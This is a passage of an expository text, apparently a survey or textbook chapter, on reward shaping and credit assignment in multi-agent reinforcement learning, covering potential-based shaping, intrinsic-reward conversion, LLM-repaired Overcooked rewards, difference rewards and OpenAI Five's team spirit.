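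A designer who knew these numbers could keep $\lambda$ below 2, but designers rarely know what the best plan would earn, since the point of training is to find it. The safe range can also be much smaller. If plan C earns nothing from the task but triggers a 1-point bonus 100 times, it beats plan A when $100\lambda > 10 + 3\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting that reward.

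### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a solution in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Agents gain reward when they reach a more promising state and lose it when they leave for a worse one. Suppose the potential in Overcooked is 3 for each onion in the pot, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The cooks add one onion in each of the first two steps. The episode ends with the third step, and the potential is then zero.

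| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −6.0 | −4.86 |

The last column adds up to zero. An ordinary bonus of 3 points per onion would have given the cooks $3 + 0.9 \times 3 = 5.7$ points, whether or not they delivered a soup.

The same cancellation happens in any episode. The potential of each state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agents arrive and once with a minus sign when they leave. Over $N$ steps, only the two ends remain:

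$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agents' policies don't affect the starting state $s_0$. If the final potential is zero, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so it can't change their ranking. Plans A and B remain 2 points apart whatever the weight $\lambda$, because multiplying $F$ by $\lambda$ changes both plans' totals by the same amount.

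The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, the starting potential is zero, and plan A ends in a state with potential 0 while plan B ends in one with potential 3. Plan B then earns $8 + 3 = 11$ and beats plan A. Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode fixes this. The rule has to apply to defeats and timeouts as well as victories. It takes points away from a team at the moment it wins, but the team received those points earlier for getting close to winning. A task that never ends doesn't need this rule if $\gamma < 1$ and the potentials are bounded, because the factor $\gamma^N$ shrinks the final potential's contribution towards zero.

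Despite the cancellation, a loop can earn a nonzero reward. If a state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, waiting there earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ per step. But waiting also postpones the reward of 10 for ending the episode from that state. The discounted total is 10 however long the agents wait, so they gain nothing by waiting.

Potential-based shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning that stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-values at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero, so the designer is in effect providing a first guess that experience can correct. This equivalence holds for greedy and epsilon-greedy agents, but not for neural networks in general. Bahrpeyma cites deep reinforcement learning experiments in which adding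 a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

The best potential for a state is its true value under the best policy. Suppose the team is choosing between plans A and B, all the task reward comes at the end, and $\gamma = 1$. The current state is worth 10, and the next state is worth 10 under plan A and 8 under plan B. With these values as potentials, the step towards plan A earns a shaping reward of 0 and the step towards plan B earns −2, so the team learns at once that plan A is better. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. A bad estimate can slow learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

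### From one agent to a team

If all the agents receive the same potential-based shaping reward, every joint policy's return changes by the same constant, so the best joint policy is still the best. The agents don't need to observe the states that the potential depends on, because the intermediate potentials cancel in every possible episode. A designer can therefore base the potential on the full state during centralized training.

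Each agent can also have its own potential $\Phi_i$. The agents then have different rewards during training, so they are no longer playing a purely cooperative game. They are playing a general-sum stochastic game, in which several players move through a series of states and each has its own reward function. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of such a game unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result with a different technique and added a converse.

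A Nash equilibrium depends only on what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Agent $i$'s shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whether or not it changes its policy, so its gain from switching is the same with shaping as without it. A set of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without shaping.

In the climbing game, for example, suppose the starting potential is 4 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2. Every number in agent 1's table falls by 4, and every number in agent 2's table rises by 2. The equilibria are still the joint action that gives each agent a task reward of 11 and the one that gives each 7. The better one is still as hard to find, because the difference between rows 1 and 3 is unchanged for agent 1. A potential that depends only on the state can't help with a single simultaneous choice, because it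 doesn't distinguish between the actions. It is useful in longer tasks, where it can reward intermediate progress.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium a team will learn or how quickly it will learn. In the hunting task of Böhmer and colleagues, the prey on the mountain is worth 10 and the prey in the valley 5. A potential that rises with altitude would draw the agents' early exploration towards the mountain, while one that falls with altitude would draw it towards the valley. Both leave the value of each catch unchanged, but the second could easily lead the team to settle for 5. A designer can also use this effect deliberately to steer a team towards a preferred equilibrium.

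In their converse result, Lu and colleagues show that if an added reward depends only on the current and next states and is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibrium. In their construction, one player can reach the same place directly or by a detour, and a reward that isn't potential-based can give the two routes different totals. If the detour collects 4 more points of added reward, for example, they choose a task that pays 2 points for going directly. The direct route is then better by 2 points under the task reward alone, but the detour is better by 2 when the added reward is included.

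The potential-based form is therefore "necessary" only in the sense that a designer who knows nothing about the task can't be sure any other form is safe. Another form may still be harmless in a particular task. In the opening example, an ordinary bonus with a weight below 2 does not change which of plans A and B is better.

Potentials may also change during training, which matters if they come from a reward model that is still learning. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended their result to this case, provided that agents give back the same potential on leaving a state that they received on entering it. If agents receive 5 on entering but give back only 2 on leaving, because the two steps use different versions of the potential, they gain 3 points just for passing through the state (ignoring discounting).

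Errors like this can occur when a system trains on stored experience and updates only part of each record. Bahrpeyma notes that recalculating both potentials with the latest version avoids the mismatch. But the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't show that it will learn well from them.

### Converting an arbitrary reward

Many useful added rewards are not naturally differences between potentials. For example, an event bonus rewards something the agents did, and a novelty reward depends on everything they have done so far. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert such rewards into a form that doesn't change which team behaviour is best.

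Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general conversion in 2015, using a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion does not always preserve the best policy. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that it preserves the best choice of first action in an episode, but not necessarily of later actions.

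Such potentials can lower some Q-values more than others, which can change which action ranks highest. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and their potentials are 3 and 0, the shaped values are 7 and 8, so the worse action now ranks higher. An earlier method by Wiewiora and colleagues avoids this by adding the potential back whenever the agent chooses an action. However, this changes how the agent selects actions, so changing the reward alone is not enough.

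A simpler conversion appears in Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. It pays the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then takes it all back. If $F_t$ is the original reward at step $t$, the converted reward is

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{before the last step} \\ -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n & \text{at the last step, } t = N-1 \end{cases}$$

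The negative exponent adjusts for discounting, so the earlier rewards and the final deduction sum to zero in every episode when discounted to the start. The proof requires that the reward at each step does not depend on later actions. Most novelty rewards and event bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being in a position to influence what happens next, does not.

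The adjustment for discounting can make the deduction very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1-point bonus on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction of about 2.7 points at the end. In a 400-step Overcooked episode, the deduction would be about 55 points. Agents may also learn that states late in an episode are bad because the deduction happens there. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average intrinsic reward from each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

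They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic reward is $\alpha / n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state within the episode. The table shows how many million steps each agent needed to reach the goal reliably and, in brackets, its average episode length afterwards, where shorter is better.

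| Intrinsic reward | Small bonus ($\alpha = 0.005$, $\gamma = 0.99$) | Large bonus ($\alpha = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.995$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 (35.9) | never |
| Unconverted | 1.46 (37.3) | 6.07 (62.0) |
| Converted | 2.29 (37.1) | never |
| Converted, average subtracted | 1.67 (36.4) | 1.26 (51.2) |

With the large bonus, the agent trained on the version with the average subtracted learned almost five times as fast as the one trained on the unconverted reward, and it found shorter routes. The basic conversion has the same theoretical guarantee about the best policy, but the guarantee was of little use because the agent failed to learn the task. With the small bonus, the agent trained on the unconverted reward learned fastest, but the agent with no bonus ended up with the best policy.

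In a second test, repeated over ten runs, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge without falling off. An unconverted novelty reward distracted it from reaching the goal, but with the converted reward with the average subtracted, it did as well as with no bonus. On a longer cliff, the converted reward led to significantly higher returns than no bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable policy. All of these tests used a single agent. The method's logic also applies to teams, since each agent's intrinsic rewards add up to zero whatever its teammates do. However, a team that shared one reward would also have to assign credit for the final deduction.

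Forbes and colleagues later generalized the method by letting the designer choose when to take back each reward. Taking it back at the end of the episode gives the original method, while taking it back immediately leaves no intrinsic reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, taking back a 1-point bonus after ten steps would require a deduction of only about 1.1 points. They prove that the resulting family of rewards includes every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies. The designer still has to choose a delay long enough for the bonus to be useful but short enough to keep the deduction manageable.

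Another method, ADOPS (2025), corrects the intrinsic reward at each step instead of cancelling it over the episode. As Bahrpeyma describes it, ADOPS uses the agent's value estimates to ensure that actions worse for the task stay worse after the bonus is added. This allows the total intrinsic reward to differ between policies. However, the guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the correction depends on value estimates that may be poor before the agent has found any task reward.

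### Common sense as a potential

A potential can come from a vision-language model instead of a formula. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained one this way for a simulated football team in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All 11 players learn, a match lasts up to 3,000 steps, and the only task reward is for scoring a goal. The researchers wanted the team to win and to play in a way people would recognize as sensible football.

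At each step, their system draws the pitch as a picture, with coloured dots for the players and lines showing each team's formation. CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions, then compares the picture with a written instruction, such as "three blue formation lines are parallel and have proper spacing". It converts each into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists is the potential. The players therefore gain reward when the picture fits the instruction better than before. Ma and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end of the match, as the theorem requires.

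No single instruction suits all of training, so the researchers wrote seven, covering areas such as attack, defence, passing and formation. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model used a replay and the training records to select the next instruction. The models also determined what counted as following each instruction.

The method builds on MAPPO. Against an easy opponent, the team trained with it learned more slowly than the team trained with MAPPO alone, but won more often by the end. Against a hard opponent, the method's advantage was much larger. There, the MAPPO team stopped improving after about 15 million of the 28 million training steps. It had learned to let one player dribble towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner. The team with the vision-based potential learned to pass and hold its positions.

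Another MAPPO team received potential-based rewards calculated from 2018 World Cup data, which gave each position of the ball a potential according to how likely it was to lead to a goal. This team also did worse than the one with the vision-based potential, so the advantage doesn't come just from adding a potential. But Ma and colleagues report searching for the best weight only for their own method, so tuning may explain some of the gap. In a further test with four learning players, they used the same random seed for every method, so that result is based on one run per method.

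According to the theorem, the weight on a potential-based reward has no effect on which policies are best, but it can still affect how well a team learns. In the experiments, a weight of 0.5 led to a higher win rate than 0.1 or 1. Ma and colleagues suggest that at 1 the shaping reward outweighed the rare reward for goals, which made good football harder to learn.

When a team trained with a single instruction throughout, its style followed that instruction. An instruction about attacking led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more passes. The instruction could not have made this difference if every team had found the same best policy, so either several styles are equally good or the teams had not finished learning. The second explanation seems likely in such a difficult task, and if it is right, we can't use the theorem to predict whether the styles would survive further training.

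### Why the theorem does not cover LIGHT

LIGHT penalizes each agent at every step for the distance between its action probabilities and those that expert rules recommend. These penalties don't cancel over a 20-step battle, so a team with an average distance of 0.85 collects −17 points before weighting, while one with an average distance of 0.25 collects −5. If the first team follows plan A and the second follows plan B, their totals are $10 - 17\lambda$ and $8 - 5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Plan B scores higher when $\lambda$ is above one sixth.

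LIGHT's reward also changes with the agent's own action values, whereas the standard theorem covers rewards calculated from states. Bahrpeyma points out that even a potential would lose its simple guarantee if it depended on the learner's policy or value estimates. One could add these to the state, but a result about the enlarged problem would not show that the original task keeps the same best policies.

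Offsetting the penalties at the end of the episode, as in the conversion above, would make LIGHT's total intrinsic reward zero for every policy, so it would no longer affect how policies rank. But LIGHT also has a separate loss for each agent, which would need its own analysis. The evidence that LIGHT leads to good policies is therefore only experimental, and it applies to the battles and weights that Wu and colleagues tested.

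### Making the added reward answer to the task

A training system can also adjust the intrinsic reward according to its effect on the task, instead of restricting the reward's form. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) learns an intrinsic reward function for each agent together with that agent's policy. It updates each policy to increase the agent's combined intrinsic and task reward, and updates the intrinsic reward functions so that the policies trained on them earn more task reward.

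Suppose the reward function gives a marine a positive reward for retreating, and this makes the team lose more often. LIIR estimates how a slightly smaller reward would have changed the marine's policy, and how that would have changed the team's task return. It then lowers the reward. This lets LIIR give teammates different rewards without a designer having to work out what each one deserves.

This makes the intrinsic reward likely to help with the task, but does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same throughout training. The system only makes small changes that it estimates will help, so it can stop at a solution that no small change improves. Like the learned reward in the Hanabi experiment, it also needs some task reward to learn from.

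LIIR did better than several existing methods in StarCraft battles. One peer reviewer on NeurIPS's *LIIR* page (2019) observed that many of the learned reward curves overlapped, which raises the question of how much the agents' rewards differed. Two reviewers also asked how the researchers had chosen $\lambda$. Learning the reward function makes this choice less important but doesn't eliminate it.

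LIGS, which Mguni and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns both where to add intrinsic rewards and what they should be. This could help in a task where the agents get stuck at only a few points, such as the door with two switches. Adding rewards in fewer places also makes them less likely to distort the agents' behaviour. But only the form of the rewards can protect the ranking of policies, since even a reward in a single state could give plan B its extra point in the opening example.

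The simplest alternative is to fade $\lambda$ to zero during training. Behboudian and colleagues proposed this in a method called PIES after showing that the 2015 conversion was flawed. By the end of training, the best policies are the same as under the task reward alone, whatever the intrinsic reward was.

Fading doesn't guarantee that the agents will recover from what they learned earlier. Suppose $\lambda$ falls steadily from 4 to 0 in the example with plans A and B. Plan B is better for the first half of training. Plan A then takes the lead, but only by a tiny amount at first. After 60% of training, $\lambda$ is 1.6 and plan A leads by 0.4 points, and its lead reaches the full 2 points only at the end. By then the agents may have almost stopped exploring, so they may never try plan A, especially if it requires several of them to change their behaviour at once. A designer can allow for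 this by continuing to train, with some exploration, after the weight reaches zero, but the agents get no help from the hint during those extra steps.

EFXplorer, the November 2026 method by Son and colleagues, treats exploration as a problem with a constraint. It looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the most intrinsic reward among those that do at least as well at the task as a reference policy $\hat\pi$, such as the one from the previous update:

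$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i J_i^{\text{int}}(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge J^{\text{task}}(\hat\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return. The constraint aims to stop the team from getting worse, not to preserve the best policy as potential-based shaping does. A team that has settled on the joint action worth 7 in the climbing game would satisfy the constraint by staying there.

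Son and colleagues prove that the task return will not fall if, in every state, the new policy uses only joint actions that are at least as good for the task as the reference policy's average. They can't check this for every state and action, so their method approximates this condition using sampled episodes and learned value estimates. The proof therefore does not guarantee that each real update will keep the task return from falling.

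The paper also gives a bound on one source of error, which is that the system evaluates the new policy in the situations that the old policy encountered. For $N$ agents, the error in the estimated task return is at most

$$\frac{4 \epsilon \gamma N \alpha}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any joint action and $\alpha$ is the largest change in any agent's action probabilities. With eight agents, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is about 32. The true error may be far smaller, but a bound this loose gives little assurance about a task worth 10 points. It also leaves out errors in the value estimates themselves.

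The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Son and colleagues tested both a fixed weighted sum and a standard method for constrained problems, which adjusts the weight on the task automatically during training. The latter needed a high initial weight to keep the team's coordination from collapsing. EFXplorer did not need this tuning, but its adaptive exploration budget was important. The agents hardly explored when the budget was fixed at zero, and their coordination broke down when it was fixed at a high level. All these tests used novelty as the intrinsic reward, and the researchers mention human preferences only as a possible extension.

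### Protecting the task means not protecting the preference

Now suppose people prefer plan B, perhaps because it keeps more of the team alive, even though it wins slightly less often. If the designer expresses this preference as a potential, plan A remains 2 points better, and a team that learns well enough will still choose plan A. Increasing the weight or improving the potential doesn't change this.

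This suits a preference meant as guidance, but not one meant as an objective. A designer who thinks plan B's advantages are worth 2 points of task reward has to give plan B a reward that doesn't cancel out, with a weight above 2 in this example. LIIR doesn't protect an objective either, since it tends to remove any reward that lowers the task return. EFXplorer could in principle keep a preference permanently, but only to the extent that this doesn't lower the task return below the reference policy's.

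A trained team may still play in the preferred style even though its rewards do not guarantee that the style will last, as the football teams did when their style matched the instruction. The style may last if it happens to be one of the best ways to win. But if it remains only because training stopped early, a designer who continues training to win a few more matches could lose it without changing the reward.

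## Bonuses that reward the wrong event or the wrong teammate

Designers who add rewards by hand often attach points to a few events that look like progress instead of using potentials. Such bonuses can go wrong in two ways. A *wrong-event* error rewards something that doesn't help with the task, such as cooking a soup that the kitchen won't accept. A *wrong-teammate* error rewards a useful event but gives all the points to the agent that completed it and none to the agent that made it possible. In the 2026 revision of *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor found that the wrong-teammate error did more damage.

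### One-onion soups

Their most detailed experiments use Forced Coordination, the Overcooked kitchen where neither chef can make a soup alone. A counter separates the two chefs. The supplier's side has the onions and dishes, and the cook's side has the pots and the serving window, so the supplier has to pass every onion and dish across the counter.

Trained with only the task reward for valid soups, the teams in all five runs ended with a return of zero. The game's built-in bonuses (3 points for potting an ingredient, 3 for a dish and 5 for a cooked soup) are supposed to help, and they go to the chef who performs the action. But chefs can start cooking before the recipe is complete, and they earn the 5 points whether or not the soup is valid.

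Teams trained with these bonuses learned to exploit that. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

A one-onion soup earns $3 + 3 + 5 = 11$ points in bonuses, while the standard three-onion soup earns 17. The two extra onions add only 6 points and require two more trips. The 20 points for delivery make the full recipe clearly worthwhile, but a team that has never delivered a valid soup has never received them. The supplier has even less reason to fetch the extra onions, because its own bonus is 3 points for the dish, however many onions are in the pot.

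In one training run, Urgun and Gungor tried to fix this by penalizing chefs for starting an incomplete recipe or picking up an invalid soup. The team stopped delivering invalid soups, but it didn't deliver any valid ones either.

### Who receives the points

Urgun and Gungor then kept the bonuses the same and changed only who received them. When only the acting chef received them, the average return was 0.4, or about one valid soup in 50 episodes. The average rose to 65.6, or more than three valid soups per episode, when the two chefs shared them. The teams that shared bonuses had learned to cooperate, but they also delivered 1.2 invalid soups per episode, which the bonuses still rewarded.

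A second test started from a repaired reward that discourages invalid soups. When the cook puts a useful onion in the pot, this reward gives 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the cook and left the other terms unchanged, the average return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful onions put in pots fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

| Events rewarded | Return when the acting chef gets the credit | Return when the chefs share it |
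|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.4 | 65.6 |
| Repaired bonuses | 0.4 | about 68 |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds. In both rows, the return fell in every seed when sharing stopped. The rows use different seeds, so the small difference between 65.6 and 68 means little, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. Correcting the wrong-event error was not enough to get the team working in this kitchen, whereas correcting the wrong-teammate error was.

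To see why, suppose the cook is still unskilled and puts half of the onions it receives in the pot. With shared credit, the supplier gets an average of $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ points for each onion it passes across the counter, within a few steps. Without shared credit, it gets nothing for the onion until the team completes a valid soup, which takes two more onions, a dish and a cook that can use them. Early in training this almost never happens, so the supplier gets almost no signal that passing onions is better than standing still.

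Once the supplier stops, the cook has nothing to put in the pot and can't practise. Neither chef can then improve matters alone, because the supplier gains nothing by passing onions to a cook who ignores them, and the cook gains nothing by waiting for onions that never arrive. Doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium of the task itself, and the cook's bonus gives the supplier no incentive to leave it. Event bonuses can also create new equilibria, since they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) raises this risk for reward shaping in teams generally.

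### Repairing a reward with a language model

A language model wrote the repaired reward using Urgun and Gungor's measurements of what each candidate reward encourages. One measurement is the reward for an undesirable event minus the reward for staying in place. Under the built-in bonuses, this difference is +5 for picking up an invalid soup, so a chef earns more by picking it up than by staying in place. Other measurements show which agent receives credit for cooperative steps. The model uses the results to revise the reward, which is a short program, and the system trains a new team on each version.

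The measurements guide the model's revisions, but the system chooses between the finished candidates by task return alone. Selecting by return matters because agents could learn nothing from a reward that scores well on every measurement, as happened with the purely punitive version. The table shows the search in Forced Coordination, with one training run per reward.

| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Task return | Invalid soups per episode |
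|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing onions | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Same, with pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Same, plus credit to supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The biggest improvement came with shared credit for placing onions. That version also added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, so we can't tell from the search alone which change was responsible. We can tell from the experiment with the 6 points, where changing the pickup gap from +0.01 to −0.01, the "right" sign, made almost no difference to the return.

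The system selected the last reward in the table, and the researchers then trained new teams on it with five unused seeds. The average return was 87.2, well below the 128.7 that led to its selection. Such a drop is common when a search picks the best of several noisy results. The shared built-in bonuses reached 65.6 on the same seeds, but the 95% interval for the selected reward's improvement over them runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so the improvement could be zero. On the other five seeds, used for the credit experiment, the repaired reward reached only about 68. With twice as much training, it reached 168.0, but its advantage over each alternative could again be zero.

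The evidence that the measurements help the language model is somewhat better. Without them, the same model produced a reward with a return of 37.3, and here the interval for the difference (5.9 to 93.9) excludes zero. In a second kitchen, where coordination is less of a bottleneck, the two versions had nearly equal returns of 380.4 and 372.1. There, the model without measurements had also identified the problem with incomplete recipes.

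A hand-made reward in Level-Based Foraging also rewarded the wrong event. It gave each agent points for approaching its nearest food, even if this took the team away from food that the agents had to collect together. Agents earned an average of 0.056 points for such steps but only 0.031 for progress towards the common target. Under the repaired reward, the averages were −0.010 and 0.086.

The hand-made reward nearly doubled the average return during training, compared with the task reward alone. But its teams finished with a return of 0.664, against 0.704 for teams with no added reward. That difference is well within the variation between seeds, so the shaping sped up learning without improving the final result. Stopping both runs early would have made the hand-made reward look much better. Teams trained on the repaired reward reached 0.882 and collected all the food in 75% of episodes rather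 than 46%.

Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, with two agents and a single language model. They also designed the measurements for each task by hand, which is probably the most important limit, because a researcher who writes a test for invalid soups already suspects that the reward encourages them. The experiments show that a language model can use such a test to repair a reward, but they don't show that it can find an error nobody has thought of.

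### When the split makes no difference

Credit allocation matters only if the learning algorithm keeps the agents' rewards separate. VDN and QMIX normally learn from a single reward for the whole team. Rewards of 4.5 and 1.5 have the same total as rewards of 6 and 0, so these methods would learn the same thing from either split. The same is true of MAGPIE, which trains the team on the sum of its agents' learned rewards.

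Learning from the sum avoids wrong-teammate errors, but it also discards correct information about who contributed what, which the algorithm then has to infer. It also does not prevent wrong-event errors, because a team that earns 5 points for picking up an invalid soup has the same incentive to do so whichever chef the points are assigned to.

### Difference rewards

Instead of deciding by hand who deserves credit, a training system can calculate what each agent contributed. A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had done something else, usually nothing:

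$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay the same, and $c_i$ is the default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea in the late 1990s. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

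Suppose two fire crews each choose a plot of land to soak. Soaking plot A saves 4 hectares, soaking plot B saves 3, and soaking a plot twice saves nothing extra. If both crews choose A, the team saves 4 hectares. It would still save 4 if either crew were absent, so both difference rewards are zero. If crew 1 chooses A and crew 2 chooses B, the team saves 7. Without crew 1 it would save 3, and without crew 2 it would save 4, so crew 1's difference reward is 4 and crew 2's is 3.

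| Choices | Shared reward for each crew | One point per crew for soaking a plot | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Crew 1 chooses A, crew 2 chooses B | 7 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 3 |

The bonus of one point per plot gives crew 2 no reason to move from A to B. If crew 2 moves, its difference reward rises by 3, the same amount the team gains. The two changes always match because the subtracted term is the team's reward without crew 2, which doesn't depend on what crew 2 chooses.

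The shared reward also rises by 3, so it gives the same incentive, but it is noisier. If six other crews are working elsewhere and their results vary by 20 hectares from one attempt to the next, crew 2 will struggle to notice its own contribution of 3. The difference reward removes this noise by subtracting the other crews' results, provided that those results don't depend on what crew 2 does.

An agent's own costs can be as misleading as a badly chosen bonus. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives an example in which six drivers travel between two towns. When they split evenly over two routes, each driver has a cost of 83. After a new connecting road opens, every driver takes their own lowest-cost route, and each has a cost of 92. The drivers ignore the congestion they cause for others, which a difference reward would include.

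The main practical difficulty is finding out what would have happened otherwise. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator to measure this. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The simulator replays each step once per agent, leaving out that agent's fire suppression. The original step and the replay use the same random events, so the difference between them comes from the agent, not luck. In a test with separate random events, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger.

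Moghaddasi trained MAPPO teams with four kinds of reward or credit, using eight seeds for each. The burn score measures how long the average cell burned, so lower is better.

| What each agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Points for treating cells in or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a trained network | 27.0% |

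Difference rewards beat both the shared reward and the points for nearby cells in all eight pairs of runs. The points reward the wrong event, because agents earn them even when the treatment saves nothing. They also reward duplicated work too much, since two agents who treat the same cell both earn the full amount. The points still did better than the shared reward, so an imperfect individual bonus can be useful.

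The last row of the table shows the risk of replacing replays with a method that needs less compute. In this method, which is similar to COMA's, networks learn to estimate each action's value. They predicted the team's total return very well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit calculated from replays. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Most of the return depends on how the fire spreads, so a network can predict it accurately while learning very little about the effect of one agent's action.

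Even when difference rewards are calculated exactly, they match an agent's gain to the team's gain only one step at a time. The match can fail over a whole episode because an agent's actions also affect the situations in which it later earns rewards. In the wildfire simulator, agents earn credit for burning that they prevent, so in principle they could earn more by keeping the fire alive. The lower burn scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem there, but it could be in another task.

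Calculating credit one step at a time would also repeat the mistake in Forced Coordination. Suppose the team earns a bonus when the cook puts an onion in the pot. The cook gets full credit because the bonus disappears without that action. The supplier gets zero because the onion is already on the counter, so nothing the supplier does in that step affects the bonus. This split led to the return of 0.4. Replaying several steps from the moment the supplier passed the onion would solve the problem but require more computation. Moghaddasi suggests doing the same for firebreaks, which save land only when the fire reaches them.

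Choosing the default action can also be difficult. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative that avoids this choice by subtracting the average result over the actions the agent might have chosen under its current policy. Another difficulty is that some tasks need several agents at once. If two foragers must stand next to an item to collect it, the first to arrive has a difference reward of zero until its partner arrives, because removing that forager would change nothing.

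Researchers now use the same idea for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures an agent's contribution by comparing results with and without it. In the system described in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine part of an image and another writes the report. The paper points out that the writer may compensate when one examiner's findings are missing, so the difference in results partly measures how well the writer copes with an unusual input.

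None of these calculations helps when the task reward is always zero, because the differences are then zero too. The wildfire team avoids this problem because it receives a reward at every step. In a sparse task, a designer would have to apply difference rewards to a shaped team reward, which may itself reward the wrong events.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known system to combine individual and team bonuses is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base in a game of about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward with about 20 components, which the developers chose at the start from their knowledge of the game. For example, a hero loses 1 point for dying and gains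 0.006 for each unit of gold, while every hero on the team gains 5 for a win.

Some reward components correct others. Killing an enemy hero already earns points through the gold and experience it brings, so the designers subtracted 0.6 per kill to avoid rewarding it too much. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that two teams couldn't both gain by leaving each other alone. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantees don't apply to it.

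To decide who receives the points, they used a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that they called "team spirit". If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With $\tau = 0$, the hero keeps all 10. With $\tau = 0.3$, it receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 2. The total is always 10, so team spirit changes only how the team divides it. The 4.5 and 1.5 points in the repaired Overcooked reward correspond to $\tau = 0.5$, and the 6 and 0 points to $\tau = 0$.

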